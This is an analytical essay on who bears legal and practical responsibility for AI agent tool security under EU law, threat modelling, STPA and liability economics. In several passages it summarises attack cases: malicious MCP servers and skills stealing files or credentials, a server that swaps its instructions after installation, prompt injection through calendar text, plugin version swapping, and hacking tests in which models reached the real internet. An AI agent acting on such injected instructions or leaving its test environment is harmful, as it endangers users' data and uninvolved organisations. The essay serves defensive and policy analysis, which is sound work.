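Public authorities can use the Cyber Resilience Act against an insecure product, but victims who want compensation need another law. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers more software than the Act. According to its recital on software, in a copy published by Lexaris, software is a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer.

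A directive takes effect through national legislation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass that legislation, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the new rules cover products marketed after that date. If a country misses the deadline, someone suing a private company there would probably have to rely on the older rules until the legislation passes.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the test summarised in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a court considers how the manufacturer presents the product. It also considers the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with the product, which matters for an assistant whose main attraction is that users can add tools.

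If a defective component causes harm, the victim can claim from its maker as well as from the manufacturer of the finished product. Component makers include the makers of integrated software, as heise online's *Software providers beware* notes. The directive exempts open-source software that people develop and supply outside a commercial activity, though lawyers and developers still dispute how far the exemption extends. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the victim can claim from that company but not from the volunteers who wrote it. Even software supplied free of charge can lose the exemption, because supplying it in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals.

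The directive would help only some of the PDF reader's victims, because it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. A user whose family photographs the PDF reader deleted might have a claim. A user whose tax records it copied could not claim for the loss of privacy alone, and the law firm could not claim for its lost contracts. Theft of credentials, the aim of the malicious skills on skills.sh, would often fall outside the directive too. Victims can still claim under other national rules, such as contract or negligence law, but they may have to prove fault.

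### Four parties under the two laws

The table shows where the organisations around an agent would probably stand.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation behind an open protocol | Steward of the software it supports | Exempt if the software is non-commercial | Which legal entity is the steward? |
| Free registry | No duties merely for hosting or listing software | Not a manufacturer of the listed software | When does a catalogue become a commercial distributor? |
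| Company that sells an agent | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Does it answer for tools that users add? |
| Company that uses the agent | No manufacturer's duties | Not a manufacturer | When does adapting the agent change this? |

The question about added tools matters most for execution risk. Under the Act, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it integrates a component, which according to the recitals happens in the design and development phase. A company that ships its assistant with a built-in PDF reader has plainly integrated a component. If a user adds the PDF reader later, the company has integrated only the means of adding it, so on this reading it does not have to check the reader.

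The company would still have to secure the assistant. If it promotes plugins, it can foresee that some users will install a malicious one, and its risk assessment must cover foreseeable use. The Act's recitals also apply the security requirements to products that connect through software channels such as pipes, which MCP's stdio transport normally uses. The Act doesn't require a sandbox, but a company would struggle to justify calling a default secure if it lets every added tool read the user's whole account.

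According to Orrick, the official guidance also says that manufacturers must not judge risks by their own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. They must meet the level of security the law requires, even if this means changing what the product does. Anthropic's answer to LayerX, that the flaw in its extensions fell outside its threat model, would therefore not be enough by itself. Anthropic would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the Act. No authority can enforce these requirements before December 2027, so this reading will remain untested for at least a year.

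The Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer's liability for a component depend on whether the component is within its control. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates it or agrees to someone else doing so. Merely making it technically possible to add a component, or recommending a brand, does not count as agreement. The maker of a host with a general setting for adding any server therefore probably does not control the servers added that way. A company that selects tools, distributes them through its own marketplace and presents them as part of its product has a weaker argument that it lacks control. This could discourage companies from reviewing tools, because a victim might use the review as evidence of control.

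The PDF reader's author would be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act if they sold it as a download, but usually not if they offered it only as a remote server. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, likewise describes the guidance as distinguishing software that users install from software they only access. Remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the product can't work without it and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. That probably includes the model behind a desktop agent, but not an MCP server run by an unrelated party. A separate EU directive on network security covers larger cloud providers.

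The Act created the role of open-source software steward for foundations. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. Article 24 requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. They do not have to certify that the software meets the Act's security requirements.

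Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) reads the definition as broad enough to cover the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund under the Linux Foundation, which may therefore be the legal entity responsible for MCP's SDKs. The written specification is not a product because it is not computer code. MCP's maintainers already have a security policy, and Article 24 would not require them to restrict launch commands or start servers in a sandbox.

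The Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, objects that lawmakers assumed a steward could impose policies on a project. Open-source developers often don't work that way. Heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that most open-source projects have no steward. The role therefore helps most with prominent projects such as MCP and hardly at all with a PDF reader that one person publishes for free.

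A registry has even fewer duties. Under the Act's recitals, hosting software in a package manager or an open repository does not by itself amount to putting it on the market. The MCP Registry is even less likely to count as doing so, because it charges nothing and stores no code. A marketplace that supplies software commercially would be a distributor. It would have to check for the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product complies, and stop supplying a product if it had reason to believe that the product did not comply. It would not have to scan the code. Nobody has settled whether a free plugin catalogue inside a paid agent counts as a commercial activity.

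The law firm that gives the assistant to its staff is using a product, not supplying one, so it has no manufacturer's duties. The Act leaves buyers free to demand stricter security than the legal minimum. If the firm combined the assistant and the PDF reader into a product for its clients, it would become a manufacturer and would have to check both.

### What disclaimers can still do

Anthropic's plugin warnings and the MCP Registry's terms both leave users to judge what they install. But under Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A user who clicked "I accept" could still claim compensation if a defective agent destroyed their personal files.

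Warnings can affect how much safety a user is entitled to expect, so a clear notice that a plugin can delete files may help a company defend itself. But a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe in law. A manufacturer also cannot use its terms of service to avoid the Cyber Resilience Act, because a product that fails the Act's requirements may not go on the market, even if buyers have agreed to those terms.

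Disclaimers have more effect where neither law applies. The MCP Registry, for example, probably has no duty under either law to check the PDF reader, so users lose little when it disclaims responsibility. A law firm seeking compensation for lost contracts would have to rely on its agreement with the vendor and on national law, where limits on liability may be valid.

### The NSA's advice on MCP

In May 2026, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) criticised MCP's design and gave nine recommendations for using it safely. It compared MCP to early web protocols, which left important choices to implementers, and found that MCP's security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It called for clearer specifications, but addressed most of its recommendations to organisations that adopt MCP and some to developers of clients and servers.

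The NSA recommends treating every tool as potentially high-risk and isolating it with the operating system's own controls. An organisation that followed this advice could contain the PDF reader well by denying the server any files or internal networks it does not need and filtering its outside connections. The tax records would then be safe even if a scanner had missed the malicious code and an employee had approved the installation.

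The NSA also prefers local servers for private data, because less of the data leaves the organisation. This is sensible only if the organisation also follows the advice on isolation. The agency suggests using the MCP Registry's software to maintain an internal list of available servers. The organisation would have to review those servers itself.

The agency warned that a trusted server can often gain new abilities without a new approval, a problem AIR later demonstrated with plugins. It described a test in which researchers used a malicious server to extract a user's WhatsApp messages. The server showed harmless instructions at installation and replaced them after its second use. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of tools and their versions, but does not explicitly recommend pinning each tool to the version the organisation reviewed.

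Some of the criticism is out of date because the July specification removed the sessions that the NSA had warned attackers could hijack. The advice on isolating tools is still relevant.

The NSA wrote the guidance as part of its work for national security systems and the US defence industry. Organisations in these fields often have staff to configure such controls. A small law firm would gain more from an assistant that confined the PDF reader by default. The Cyber Resilience Act may require manufacturers to provide that default in Europe from December 2027.

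## What the cases share, and how an unguarded boundary can be found

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells an agent will have to assess the agent's security risks. It can assess only the boundaries it knows about, and outside researchers found the problem in several of the cases so far. The table compares eight cases from 2025 and 2026 with the two older ones.

| Case and boundary | Who could have checked | What the parties had said | Who acted | Who bore the cost or risk |
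|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP launch: a command passes from a configuration to the operating system | Application developers, SDK maintainers | MCP project: deployments that restrict servers must enforce isolation themselves. LangChain: the application's author validates input | Some application makers, such as LiteLLM | Users and companies that host the applications |
| MCP Registry: an entry passes from a publisher to a host | Package registries, marketplaces, hosts | Registry: package registries and marketplaces do the scanning, and users should evaluate servers | Some marketplaces, such as Stacklok's | Users whose host relies on an unvetted catalogue |
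| Agent Skills: a script passes from a folder to a runtime | Makers of hosts, application developers | Specification: no rule on isolation. Microsoft: developers should consider a sandbox | Anthropic, with a scan for some Enterprise uploads | Users of hosts without a sandbox |
| Plugin4Shell: a reviewed plugin passes from Git to an agent | Makers of the agents | GitHub: later changes to a branch do not affect a pinned installation | Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies that had reviewed and pinned their plugins |
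| Coding agents: a local MCP server starts outside the sandbox | Makers of the agents | OpenAI: the exception is intentional, because users have trusted these tools | Microsoft, with an optional sandbox in Visual Studio Code | Users who install a malicious server |
| Trusted folders: a project's settings start a server | Makers of the agents | Anthropic: accepting the prompt covers everything in the project | Anthropic rejected the report | Developers who open a stranger's project |
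| Claude Desktop Extensions: text passes from a calendar to a command tool | Anthropic | Anthropic: the flaw is outside its threat model | Anthropic declined to act | Users who combine extensions |
| Hacking tests: a model passes from a test network to the internet | Irregular and the AI companies | Anthropic's prompts: the simulation has no internet access | Anthropic, with new rules for testers | Organisations with no part in the tests |
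| npm: an install script passes from a package to a computer | npm | npm in 2016: the scripts' usefulness outweighs the danger | pnpm in 2025, npm in 2026 | Developers and the users of their software |
| Pickle: code passes from a model file to PyTorch | PyTorch's developers, Hugging Face | Python's documentation: load only files you trust | Hugging Face and PyTorch's developers | People who loaded malicious models |

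The last column mixes actual harm with risk. The npm worms and the hacking tests damaged real systems, whereas AIR, Adversa and LayerX showed what an attacker could have done. The selection is also skewed because researchers rarely report boundaries that hold, so nobody can estimate from these cases how common the problem is.

### Patterns in the table

Parties passed the duty to check code in both directions. The MCP Registry's maintainers relied on package registries upstream and marketplaces downstream. FastMCP's maintainers cited the MCP specification, which hands security back to developers such as themselves. In each case, maintainers could hand over the duty without the other party's agreement, just by writing that it belonged to someone else.

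In other cases somebody checked the code, but users kept relying on that check even though the code could have changed since. AIR's test skill, Plugin4Shell and trust in a folder all had this weakness. npm 12 deals with it by tying each approval to one version of a package, though this would not have covered the web page in AIR's test.

Several limits existed only as text, such as the closed network described in the prompts for the hacking tests and the folder list in the PDF reader's configuration. Such a limit can itself cause harm if people who read it stop looking for a real one.

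Claude Desktop Extensions and the skills for reviewing prescriptions were dangerous in combination, and no statement in the table gives anyone the duty to examine the whole set.

The cases differ most in whether anyone knew that the check was missing. An employer who reads that MCP's stdio transport is not a sandbox can add one. But GitHub's documentation for Copilot and the prompts in the hacking tests implied that a safeguard was in place. People usually discover such a false assumption only through a test or an accident.

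However, problems seem harder to get fixed when the vendor has declined responsibility for preventing them. Anthropic fixed the missing pin check the same month AIR reported it. But it left the MCP launch mechanism, the folder prompt and the extensions unchanged, and in each case it could answer that it had never committed to preventing the problem.

Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, and there are exceptions. Google never repaired Gemini CLI, while the developers of npm and PyTorch eventually took on duties they had left to users, though npm's developers needed ten years. The older gaps haven't closed completely. Writing for the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, Srinivasan and Rao (2026) list a 2025 incident in which a model file opened a connection for an attacker as soon as it loaded.

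### Threat modelling and trust boundaries

Threat modelling is a standard way to look for such gaps before an accident. Security analysts draw a system's components and the data that moves between them. They mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts with different owners or privileges. At each boundary they ask what could go wrong and which control would prevent it.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) applies this approach to MCP. Its editors came from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google, and CoSAI's board approved it in January, although it is still labeled "draft". The paper bases its analysis on where a server's code comes from, where the code runs and what it can reach.

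Which boundary matters most depends on these answers. For a local server that uses stdio, the paper recommends a sandbox between the server and the rest of the computer. If the server runs remotely for one customer, the connection needs authentication and encryption. If many customers share a server, the operator must also keep their data apart. The paper cites a flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025 that let data cross between organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them.

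CoSAI lists 34 threats in twelve categories and matches each category with controls. Seven threats are specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and the other nineteen are conventional. A company can therefore find many of its weak points with techniques its security staff already know.

The paper is less helpful on who should apply the controls. It assigns some duties, such as requiring organisations that develop servers to sign their code. But it says local servers with access to files or commands should "always run in a sandbox" without specifying whether the host's maker, the employer or the user must provide one. Analysts can therefore mark a boundary correctly and choose the right control while leaving no one responsible for applying it.

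A diagram is also only as accurate as the beliefs of the people who draw it. Analysts who diagrammed the hacking tests from Anthropic's prompts would have drawn a closed network. The word "isolation" can also mislead. The CoSAI paper says in its overview that stdio provides "process-level isolation", but its appendix warns about a "lack of isolation" in the same arrangement. Both descriptions can be correct, because the operating system separates the memory of two programs while letting both open the user's files. A reader who saw only the overview might think the tax records were already protected.

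Threat models go out of date too. CoSAI analysed the MCP specifications of June and November 2025, so part of its advice on sessions no longer applies to the July 2026 version.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with ownership more directly. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. In one of its examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the company's cars while they were aboard moving ferries in Washington state, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) similarly argues that each AI system may operate exactly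 as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard.

The handbook illustrates the method with an aircraft's brakes. Analysts first identify the losses that the people involved would not accept and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, for example that the aircraft must slow down within a set time after landing.

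The analysts then draw a control structure, a chart showing who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. They assign each controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, responsibilities that together should enforce the constraints. For example, the flight crew decides when to brake, while an electronic control unit pulses the brakes if the wheels skid. The analysts also identify what each controller needs to know. To respond to a skid, the control unit needs information such as the speed of the wheels.

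Next, the analysts ask how each command could cause a hazard. The controller might fail to give the command, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analysts work out what could lead a controller to do any of these things.

Analysts may find unowned boundaries as soon as they draw the chart. In one of Leveson and Thomas's sample charts of a company, four units at the same level have to coordinate their projects, and nobody has the job of making sure they do. A chart can also reveal a controller that gets no information about the effect of its commands. The marketplaces in the Plugin4Shell case were such controllers, because they could not see which version of a plugin the agent installed.

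Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes how responsibility breaks down where two controllers meet. At one steel plant, a broken signal between the blast furnace and the transport department went unrepaired because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. After the US military lost a Milstar satellite in a failed launch, investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the data loaded for the flight. Each group involved in testing had assumed that another group was doing it. Anthropic's "misunderstanding" with Irregular resembles the satellite case more than the steel plant, since the plant's two departments knew that the signal was broken.

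Overlapping control can be dangerous as well. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 after an automatic warning system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew obeyed the system and the other obeyed the controller. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the crews would have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source. Adding a second party to guard a boundary therefore helps only if the two parties coordinate.

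Checks can go out of date, so STPA also recommends recording the assumptions behind a design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At a chemical company that Leveson studied, engineers classed a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. Its composition and manufacture later changed, and two explosions followed at the company's plants. The designers of a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too. A marketplace that reviews a plugin once and lists it for years similarly assumes that the review still holds.

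STPA has been used in practice, mostly outside AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Specialists from NASA and several aviation authorities tried the method on real systems in a project sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

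The AI companies' safety frameworks, by contrast, mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of identifying hazards, according to Mylius. Researchers have begun to apply STPA to frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards and derives constraints from them. One constraint is that safeguards must keep up with a model's actual capabilities.

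The evidence that STPA works better than older methods warrants some caution. Leveson and Thomas report that it found every accident scenario the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they advocate the method, and their handbook's introduction gives no figures for these comparisons. Google's estimate of four preventable incidents relies on hindsight.

The work can be slow because analysts have to go through every command several times. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model does the "tedious enumeration", software checks the structure of the result, and an engineer makes the judgments. This may reduce the labour, but the engineer still has to notice if the description given to the model leaves out a marketplace or a plugin's author.

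A harder problem for agents is that STPA works best when somebody has the authority to assign the missing duty. A company's management can tell one of its four units to coordinate the others. *Engineering a Safer World* cites research suggesting that uncertainty and risk grow with the number of management levels between two groups and their common manager. The MCP project, npm and the maker of a desktop assistant have no common manager. An analyst could show all three the same gap, and each could still decline to fill it.

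### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud companies and their customers have no common manager either, and they use published tables to divide security work. A customer who rents only computing power has to secure most of what runs on it, while one who buys a finished application leaves much more to the provider. The customer can check each row of the table for tasks that nobody is doing.

A general appeal to share responsibility is much less useful. As Leveson and Thomas warn, "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), for example, calls securing agents "a shared responsibility" and says that model developers, deployers and users must each make deliberate choices.

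CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) tries to avoid this by requiring exactly one accountable party for each activity. It divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model, and describes eight roles. Providers of agent platforms and frameworks are responsible for sandboxing their frameworks. They also have the main responsibility for safety controls when an agent runs a tool, while application developers have a supporting one. These assignments are clearer than those in most of the documents in the cases, and under them a framework maker could not leave sandboxing entirely to the application developer.

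An organisation that adopts the framework starts by listing its AI systems and sorting its vendors into the roles. It uses the tables to find unclear boundaries, rates how serious each gap is, and compares the result with its contracts. CoSAI allows 30 days for this assessment and another 90 for changes, including new contract terms.

To show how the tables divide responsibility for an incident, CoSAI imagines a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model's provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks, the cloud provider for isolating customers from each other, the application's developer for limiting the data the chatbot could reach, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for classifying the data. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show that companies would accept this division after a real leak.

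The framework is not always consistent with its own principle. One table makes the application developer accountable for plugins and gives the agent provider only a supporting role, although elsewhere the framework gives the agent provider the main responsibility for tool execution. For the most autonomous agents, the two share accountability. If the PDF reader were a plugin and stole a user's tax records, each company could cite a passage in its favour.

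CoSAI lists plugins among the provider's duties for finished applications, a category in which it includes Claude and GitHub Copilot. The entry does not distinguish between plugins the provider supplies and those a user adds, a distinction that was central to several of the cases.

None of the eight roles fits the maintainers of a protocol or the operators of a plugin registry. A company could fill in every row and still miss the MCP Registry's decision not to scan. CoSAI also leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts. This works for a bank that can negotiate with its cloud provider, but users of a free catalogue usually have no one to negotiate with.

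### Inventories of components

Any of these methods can miss a component that the analysts don't know about. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program, including those its developers took from elsewhere. CoSAI's MCP paper calls on organisations that develop MCP servers to supply a signed SBOM, and on those that deploy the servers to verify it before deploying them.

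CoSAI also recommends a central inventory of every MCP server in use, with its version, purpose and owner, and automatic searches for servers that employees have installed without approval. Naming an owner makes someone inside the organisation responsible for following up security warnings. Workloft's scan of its own skills and plugins is a small example of what a company can do with such a list.

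An inventory lists what software is present but not what that software can do. The PDF reader could be listed with the correct version and a named owner while running with access to the whole computer. An SBOM for AIR's test skill would have been the same before and after AIR changed the linked page. The listed owner is also typically an employee of the organisation that uses the server, and may have no power to change the host.

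### Harmless trial submissions

Researchers can test whether a check exists by submitting something harmless that the check ought to stop, as OX did with its test server and AIR with its skill. These tests can expose an assumption that researchers wouldn't find in any document, because they test what a marketplace does instead of what it promises. But if the item gets through, the result can be hard to interpret, as it was for OX's server, and it doesn't settle which party should have stopped the item.

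Trials can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the users whose email addresses AIR's skill collected. Anthropic avoided this in its test of approval prompts by using paid testers. AIR didn't need to advertise its skill to the public to learn that the scanners passed it, but without the advertising, it would have had no evidence of how far such a skill could spread.

A single trial also shows only how a check worked on that day. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers avoid this weakness by requiring a network check before every evaluation.

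## Who should own the risk

Even after an unguarded boundary is found, people disagree about who should guard it. Some say the protocol's maintainers, while others say the host's maker, the marketplace, the organisation that deploys the agent, or the user. Lawyers and economists have debated similar choices about accidents for decades, and their methods help to compare these five answers.

### Calabresi's test

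The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the "cheapest cost avoider" to be liable, even if that party had done nothing wrong. A court would ask who was best placed to weigh precautions against the harm they prevent, and to act on the result. Unlike in a negligence case, it would not have to decide whether somebody should have prevented the accident.

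Suppose 1,000 people at a law firm use the malicious PDF reader, and the firm can expect the resulting thefts to cost it $50,000. The table uses invented figures to compare what happens if one party acts alone.

| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The host's maker, with a default sandbox | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
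| The firm, with its own sandbox | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| The marketplace, with a review | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| The staff, who each spend an hour inspecting the tool | $60,000 | $42,500 | $102,500 |

The host's maker is the cheapest cost avoider because its sandbox gives the lowest total cost. The marketplace's review is the cheapest precaution, but it leaves most of the harm in place. The maker's advantage grows with the number of customers, because ten such firms would spend $250,000 on their own sandboxes, while the maker could build one default for all of them.

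Different figures would change the answer. If the default sandbox also blocked useful tools and cost the firm $30,000 in lost work, it would be worse than doing nothing. The firm's own sandbox would then be the best choice, because the firm could adjust it to the tools it uses.

### The protocol's maintainers

OX Security calls MCP's launch mechanism an architectural decision, not a coding error, and wants the people who control the architecture to change it. In SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, OX describes leaving security to downstream developers as "a structural failure that guarantees vulnerability at scale". According to flyingpenguin, all ten official SDKs share the mechanism. The maintainers could therefore write one check per language instead of leaving every application team to write its own. They could coordinate the change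 through the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, under which maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether it affects the others, so that they can release fixes together.

The best reply is that an SDK has no information about who wrote a command or what the program should be allowed to do. SecurityWeek also considers it fair to hold developers responsible for the security of what they build. It points out that GitHub blocked OX's test server, which shows that a company can check a server before installation.

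This reply shows that the maintainers couldn't contain harmful code by themselves. It isn't an argument against OX's proposal for a dangerous-mode switch, which would only make developers acknowledge a risk. The MCP launch case therefore strongly supports a duty to warn developers, but only weakly supports a duty to isolate every server.

### The host's maker

LayerX and Adversa both asked host makers to do more. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), a writer from a security company argues more generally that AI vendors must enforce sandboxing and permissions on the platforms where plugins run, because they control those platforms. Vendors had almost universally answered the company's vulnerability reports with some version of "It's not our problem".

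The legal publication Lawfare applies Calabresi's rule to agents. It argues that an agent's developer is generally the least-cost avoider because it chooses the design and safeguards and can spread the expense through its prices. The argument fits tools the developer ships with the agent better than tools a user adds later.

A host's maker can object that it doesn't know what each tool is for. A PDF reader may need access to one folder, while a backup program needs access to all of them. Skills and MCP servers come with no reliable declaration of the access they need, so the host has to guess or ask the user. If it guesses too strictly, it will block access that tools need, and customers may move to a competitor that allows it.

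That is a good argument about how strict the limit should be, but a poor reason to have no limit. On a personal computer, the host's maker is usually the only party that can confine the process before it starts. An employer can also do this on computers it manages, so advocates overstate their case if they say that only the host can. The best evidence for the advocates' position is the local servers that coding agents start outside their sandboxes. The makers of those agents already know how to confine shell commands, and Microsoft has shown with Visual Studio Code that a host can sandbox servers too.

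### The marketplace

A marketplace sees every submission and can remove a harmful one before more people install it. *AI agents are creating a new supply chain crisis*, by the cloud storage company Box, argues that OX's test showed that most channels that distribute agents' tools lack working checks. Box advises companies to choose marketplaces that vet publishers over those that copy everything they find. One marketplace claims to index 900,000 skills collected automatically from public repositories.

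SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* says the agent ecosystem has none of the basic controls that npm gradually adopted, such as two-factor authentication and signed packages. This is overstated, since many MCP servers reach users through npm.

A marketplace reviews a tool without knowing which files the tool will be able to reach, and usually cannot see what happens after installation. AIR's June skill is strong evidence against relying on review alone, because the reviewed file never changed and the harm could have come from a web page. Scanners also flag too many harmless skills for a marketplace to reject everything they flag.

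*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, describes a change in who paid for security evaluations, from the government that relied on the results to the vendors being evaluated. Vendors then had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. A marketplace that earns money from its publishers could face similar pressure to review their tools leniently. It is better placed to remove known malware quickly and keep copies of what it reviewed than to guarantee that a tool is safe.

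### The organisation that deploys the agent

When a law firm uses an agent, only the firm knows which folder holds its clients' contracts and how much harm a leak would do. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, recommends that companies list every MCP server in use, route all calls through one point of control, and give agents less power than the people they act for.

Singapore's government also addresses the organisations that deploy agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as a guide to deploying agents responsibly. According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the framework calls for organisations to keep humans accountable for what agents do and to agree with outside parties, such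 as model developers, on how to divide risks and duties.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a company's duty to its customers. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost and had to pay $812.02. The case is only weak guidance on third-party tools, because the chatbot was the airline's own and was on its own website.

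Most organisations would struggle to take full responsibility for the risk. McLuckie describes developers who connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before their company's platform team could ask about them, and a small law firm has no platform team. A central gateway would also miss a PDF reader that runs locally. Even a well-staffed organisation can fail, as Anthropic did when it relied on Irregular to keep its hacking tests offline. A deployer should decide what data an agent may use, but it can do that without building its own sandbox.

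### The user

Several companies rely on the user's consent. Anthropic treats acceptance of its folder prompt as consent to everything in the project, Cursor told OX that the user must accept a configuration change, and OpenAI left MCP tools outside Codex's sandbox because users had chosen to trust those tools. They argue that people are entitled to install powerful tools on their own computers, and that a company can't know users' purposes better than the users do.

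Leaving some of the cost with users also has an economic rationale, because users who expect full compensation might take less care over what they install. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, cites research suggesting that workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault, may have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

Leaving the risk with users helps only if they can recognise the danger, and in Anthropic's experiment just 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 judgment from Venice about a girl who fell against a glass wall during a school gym class. The court held the education authorities liable because they could have made the room safer, while she could only have avoided the danger by skipping the class. Users told to install only trusted tools have much the same choice.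 The comparison isn't exact, since the class was part of school and nobody has to install a PDF reader. Users can still reasonably be held responsible for what they ask an agent to do.

### Why the party best placed to act may not

The party that should act under Calabresi's test may have little reason to do so. Anderson argued in 2001 that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't suffer when it breaks. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and fraud became widespread. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

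The comparison is between whole countries, so other differences between them may have contributed. It is still a useful warning about approval prompts, because a company that can say the user approved an action has less reason to improve what happens afterward.

In the worked example, suppose the thefts would cost the host's maker only $5,000 in lost business. It would have to spend $20,000 to avoid losing $5,000, so it does nothing and the law firm loses $50,000. If the maker had to pay the firm's losses, the same $20,000 would save it about $45,000. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues more generally that liability gives AI companies a direct financial reason to find risks and build protections before release.

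Anderson also explained why software platform makers often leave security out. A platform becomes more valuable as more developers build on it, and mandatory security makes their work harder. A company therefore gains by releasing early and leaving users to deal with the consequences. This is consistent with the appeal of stdio, which lets a developer connect a tool with a few lines of configuration, but it doesn't prove that the incentive motivated anyone.

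Competition may not correct the problem, because customers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that makes a host and confines local servers could struggle to charge for that protection if customers don't know that its competitors don't provide it.

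The incentive to prevent harm is weakest when the victims are strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but not $1 to stop those computers from attacking somebody else's. This is highly relevant to the hacking tests, because the organisations that suffered were not customers of Irregular or the AI companies.

### Free riding, strong barriers and weak links

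Anderson's account concerns a party that doesn't pay for a failure. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, every party gains from security, but each would prefer another to provide it. Party *i* chooses an amount of effort *xᵢ* to maximise

*P*(*F*)*vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

Here *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system works, *vᵢ* is what a working system is worth to the party, and *cᵢ* is the cost of each unit of its effort. *F* combines everybody's efforts and can be their sum, the largest (which Varian calls "best shot") or the smallest (the "weakest link").

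Containing the PDF reader is close to a best-shot problem, because one good sandbox is enough, whether it comes from the firm or the host's maker. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. The law firm would save $45,000 by spending $25,000, so it builds the sandbox. The host's maker could build it for $20,000 but leaves the job to the firm. Varian proposes making the party with the lowest cost pay for the others' losses, which in this case gives the same result as Calabresi's rule.

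The outcome is worse for smaller customers. Suppose 100 firms each expect to lose $5,000. None would spend $25,000 on a sandbox, so all go unprotected. Together they expect to lose $500,000, or 25 times what the host's maker would have had to spend.

Plugin4Shell was a weakest-link problem. The marketplace had to review the right version of a plugin, and the agent had to install that version. If the marketplace put in nine units of effort and the agent's maker two, users would get only the security that two units provide. In such a system, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines everyone's security, and adding more parties with different costs makes the system less reliable.

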